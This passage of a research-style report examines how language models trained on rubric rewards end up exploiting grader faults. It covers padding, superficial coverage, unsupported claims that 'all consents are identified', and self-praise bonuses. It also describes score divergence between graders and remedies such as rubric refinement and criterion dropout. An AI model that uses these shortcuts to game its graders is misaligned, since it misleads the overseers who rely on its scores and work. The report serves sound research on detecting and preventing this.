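Each safeguard has some support from law or from research in other fields, but nobody has tested the combination. Comparisons with human grades also need care where several grades are defensible. Nagl cites a study in which graders chosen for their agreement with a single "correct" label performed up to 31% worse, and suggests accepting a range of grades instead. Adjusting the rubric's weights until the totals match human scores changes the standard itself, so the examiner should approve it.

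Nagl's design barely covers the software that delivers answers to the grader. A developer can extend the trial answers to test it, for example by submitting a good contract revision as a Word file with tracked changes and checking that it passes. Liu recommends that leaderboards also publish the share of answers that the grader processed. In the airline case that share was 51%, and publishing it would have exposed the fault at once. Liu also recommends that leaderboards record which version of the grading software produced each score and list the results that change with a new version.

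A score may stay uncorrected after a fault is made public. The maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard confirmed Liu's findings about their benchmark within five weeks and added warnings to the results, but the archived scores were still unchanged in early November 2026.

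## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Training a model to satisfy a rubric makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or merely benefit from a fault in the rubric or the grader. A grading error therefore changes the model's behavior, instead of only misstating its ability as it would in a test. Rubric rewards have improved models in medicine and science, but in several experiments the training score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving or begun to get worse.

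### From criteria to a reward

In the simplest method, the reward for an answer is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Here cⱼ is 1 if the grader finds criterion j satisfied and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria get 0.9 and should be worded so that an answer satisfies them by avoiding a mistake.

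Suppose the rubric for the change-of-control memo treats the termination right and the consent requirement as essential, the definition as important and the next step as optional. Its pitfall criterion is that the memo cites only provisions in the agreement. A memo that misses the consent requirement and invents a clause, but meets the other criteria, earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3.9, or 0.51. An otherwise identical memo that finds the consent requirement earns 0.77, so training favours it over the first even though it also contains the invented clause.

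Subtracting points for mistakes, as BigLaw Bench does, would have the same effect under GRPO if the weights were equal, because it would only shift and rescale the rewards. GRPO removes both changes when it compares answers to the same task.

The wording of pitfall criteria matters more. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the rubric requires a safer dose of about 150. Its pitfall criterion begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If that criterion received the usual positive weight, an answer would gain points for leaving out the warning.

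### Gains over simpler grading

Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly from reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The simplest alternative was to have the grader give each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with that, the best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

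The best method was to show the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10, rather than use the weighted sum. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used this method to train a model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the grader saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
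| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer produced about two thirds of the total gain. Converting that answer into a rubric added another four points.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because grading multiple-choice answers requires little judgment.

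The evidence from law is weaker. Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed the method, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 51 court cases. Its score on test cases rose from 71.79 to 79.49, compared with 76.92 for GPT-4.1. These scores correspond to 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, although the company reports 41 test cases. A lead of three cases over the original model and one over GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance. Autodata's experiment with 2,800 legal tasks is much stronger evidence that rubric rewards can raise scores in law.

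### Why training magnifies a fault

Suppose 1% of a model's memos contain the sentence "This memo identifies every consent the deal requires", and the grader gives those memos 0.2 more reward than they deserve. In a test, this raises the average score by only 0.002, too little to notice.

Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a standard result for where such training ends up:

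π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is its probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, an undeserved 0.2 added to the score multiplies the odds that a memo contains the sentence by e⁴, or about 55. If the memos are otherwise equally good, the share containing the sentence rises from 1% to 36%, and the average score is inflated by 0.07.

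Researchers call this reward hacking, although nothing in the calculation requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

### Points without a better memo

A memo can gain undeserved points in several ways. The examples below are invented.

| Shortcut | What the memo contains | Why it earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial coverage | One vague sentence each on termination, consent and notice | The grader accepts a mention as an analysis |
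| Padding | Six pages on general contract law | Some passage may match a criterion, and no criterion limits length |
| Asserting success | "All required consents are identified above" | The grader treats the claim as evidence |
| Neglecting the rest | Forty risks in no order, with the one that could stop the deal in the middle | No criterion concerns priorities |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53,447 cases in which a training grader passed a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, for example by naming a consent requirement but not who must consent. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or hadn't supported. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. These proportions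 hardly changed during training, so the model was producing more of the same kinds of error rather than finding new ones.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an example of padding. A criterion awards nine points for stating that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewarding self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, once with ordinary rubric grades and once with a bonus of 0.5 for answers containing self-praise. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary reward but fell to 36.1 with the bonus.

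A bonus that large probably exaggerates the problem, since few real graders would reward self-praise so heavily. But the experiment shows cause and effect clearly, because only the bonus differed between the two runs. The model didn't exploit every planted preference. It never learned to add blessings to its answers on instruction-following tasks, perhaps because it almost never wrote any for training to reinforce.

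### When the training score rises and independent grades fall

Real graders have many preferences at once, and nobody knows them in advance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore used two models to grade Qwen3-8B throughout training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, served as the independent grader. Every 20 steps, both scored the same answers to benchmarks that Qwen3-8B wasn't trained on.

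In medicine, both scores rose at first. Claude's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The fall was steeper in science, where Claude's score on ResearchQA, a test of questions about research, dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The answers themselves suggest a real decline in quality, though Claude might have disliked the later style for unrelated reasons. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Strictness alone would not explain the falling scores, because a stricter grader would have given lower scores throughout.

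Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, but the panel's rose much less and levelled off.

Every 25 steps, the researchers also measured what share of the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as passed were rejected by the whole panel. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It might have risen somewhat even if the model hadn't exploited the grader more, because real improvements become rarer as training goes on, so random false passes make up more of the new passes. The drop in the model's HealthBench score is harder to explain this way. The score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

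Neither study had experts grade the trained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the panel's members with medical and science experts, and found agreement within the range that other studies report between experts.

### A better grader doesn't complete the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues saw far less exploitation when they used GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly passed medical criteria, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

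The answers still got worse in other ways. When the panel of three graders was given the rubric, it preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The researchers trace this to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% covered verified correctness or things to avoid. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or misleading. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

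Asking the graders about conciseness may have made them harsher on long answers, but that wouldn't explain the increase in false claims. The finding weakens HealthBench as a check on rubric training, because about three quarters of the weight in its physician-written rubrics also rewards including things. A model can raise its HealthBench score by learning to include more, even if a physician would prefer its earlier answers.

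### Legal prompts tuned to a strict or lenient grader

In law, the closest evidence comes from tuning prompts, which changes a model's instructions but not the model itself. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used open questions from LEXam, the Swiss exam benchmark. A model answered questions, a grader scored the answers, and the model rewrote its instructions to fix the weaknesses. After six rounds, the researchers tested the best prompt on 2,541 new questions.

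They did this with a strict grader, DeepSeek-V3, and a lenient one, Qwen3-32B, then had each score answers written with the other's prompts. The table shows the gain over LEXam's standard prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model that answered | Strict grader, prompt tuned to it | Strict grader, prompt tuned to lenient | Lenient grader, prompt tuned to it | Lenient grader, prompt tuned to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
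| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Prompts tuned to the lenient grader transferred better for all four models. The researchers conclude that the other prompts had overfitted to the strict grader, suiting it too closely to work well elsewhere. The strict grader's feedback penalized answers for what they included, and the resulting prompts were full of prohibitions and details from particular cases. One includes an instruction not to stray to other provisions if a case points to "defamation under Art. 303 StGB". (Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code concerns false accusation.) The lenient grader's feedback focused more on omissions and led to general advice, such as setting out the legal basis and then the arguments on both sides.

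Overfitting to the grader is only part of the explanation, because it should have made prompts tuned to the strict grader do best with that grader. Instead, they did clearly worse than prompts tuned to the lenient grader for two of the models, and the difference was within the margin of error for the other two. The prompts tuned to the strict grader seem to have overfitted to the tuning questions as well.

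Elganayni and colleagues recommend tuning prompts with a lenient grader. That advice may not apply to training a model, where GPT-4o-mini's false passes did so much damage. Hundreds of training steps give far more opportunity to find a grader's weaknesses than six rewrites of a prompt. The study also had only one grader of each kind, so another difference between them could explain the result. The researchers checked ten of the most improved answers and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but also longer.

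### Changing the rubric

One remedy is to add criteria as new faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* used o3-mini to do this by comparing the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, and told it to look for answers that exploit the grading system. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

The paper's limewater example shows why an expert should review such criteria. Both carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide turn limewater milky, but the paper describes the remark that the reaction "is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition that the original rubric fails to reward. A new criterion for that remark would train the model to make a false claim.

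Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead improve the rubric before training. They show that errors in ranking the best answers do the most harm, because the exponential in the formula for π(y) gives those answers the most weight. They therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers from several models and write criteria based on the differences. They then compared models trained with these rubrics against Qwen3-8B.

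| Rubric used in training | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

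GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The method also improved scores on the two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, though the gains were smaller, at five points in health and three in finance. A law firm could use memos from its best attorneys for the comparisons.

*RubricArmor (2026)* also repairs faulty criteria before training. Yang, Guo and colleagues leave the criteria unchanged but hide a random subset at each step, so that a shortcut tied to one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. They grade all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. Hiding about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

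Duplicate criteria weaken this method because some of them usually stay visible. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers did worse than changing nothing, averaging 27.0% in medicine late in training, so criteria that are good for ranking models can be the wrong ones to emphasise in training.

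Random hiding slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the best run still fell from a peak of 69.8% to an average of 57.4% late in training. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, but the training score doesn't show when the peak occurs.

### Independent grades during training

Checking a model with a second grader can show when to stop training, provided the second grader doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues also trained a model with the self-praise bonus on instruction-following tasks. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to general prompts, it scored 10.5 and the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions.

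Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no grader. The model being trained is given the rubric and writes answers, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But it can't detect what the rubric omits, since a model can fully learn an incomplete rubric.

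Only experts can check for that, and at the speed of the JudgmentBench attorneys, scoring 100 memos at each of three points in training would take about 24 hours. The attorneys should grade without knowing which version of the model produced each memo, and some should work without the rubric so that they notice faults it doesn't cover. The developer must also keep these grades out of the reward, or the model could learn to exploit the attorneys' habits too.

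Checking the grader once before training isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 83% of medical criteria when grading an untrained model, but training then pushed the model towards the kinds of answers GPT-4o-mini misjudged. Nagl concludes that no rubric grader is yet robust to manipulation.

### Rubric or preference rewards in law

The main alternative to a rubric reward is a preference reward, which is based on pairwise comparisons of answers. Scale AI writes that rubrics outperformed "preference-based baselines" in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but those baselines used scores from 1 to 10 rather than choices between answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which rubric-trained models followed instructions better than preference-trained ones. They explain that specialist fields lack such comparisons of the two rewards because no dataset had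 both rubric scores and preferences from the same experts on the same tasks.

JudgmentBench now provides both rubrics and attorneys' preferences for legal tasks, but its 30 tasks are few for training. Its results also give reasons to doubt either as a reward. The rubrics barely recovered the intended order of quality, and a model trained on the attorneys' choices might learn to write longer memos. Models can hack preference rewards too, and researchers documented the same rise and fall in quality with them before rubric rewards became common.

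A fair test would have attorneys spend equal time writing rubrics and comparing answers for the same tasks. The developer would train one copy of a model on the rubrics and another on the comparisons, and other attorneys would compare the two models' memos blind, including pairs of equal length. The rubrics could also supply a third reward because, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out, two rubric scores imply a preference. Training on those implied preferences would show whether any difference between the first two models came from what the attorneys had judged or from the form of the reward.

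The remedies for reward hacking also need to be tested on legal tasks, since their developers worked mainly with medical, scientific, financial and general questions. For example, hiding half the criteria during a training step may be riskier in law, because a memo that misses the consent requirement can earn full marks if that criterion is hidden.
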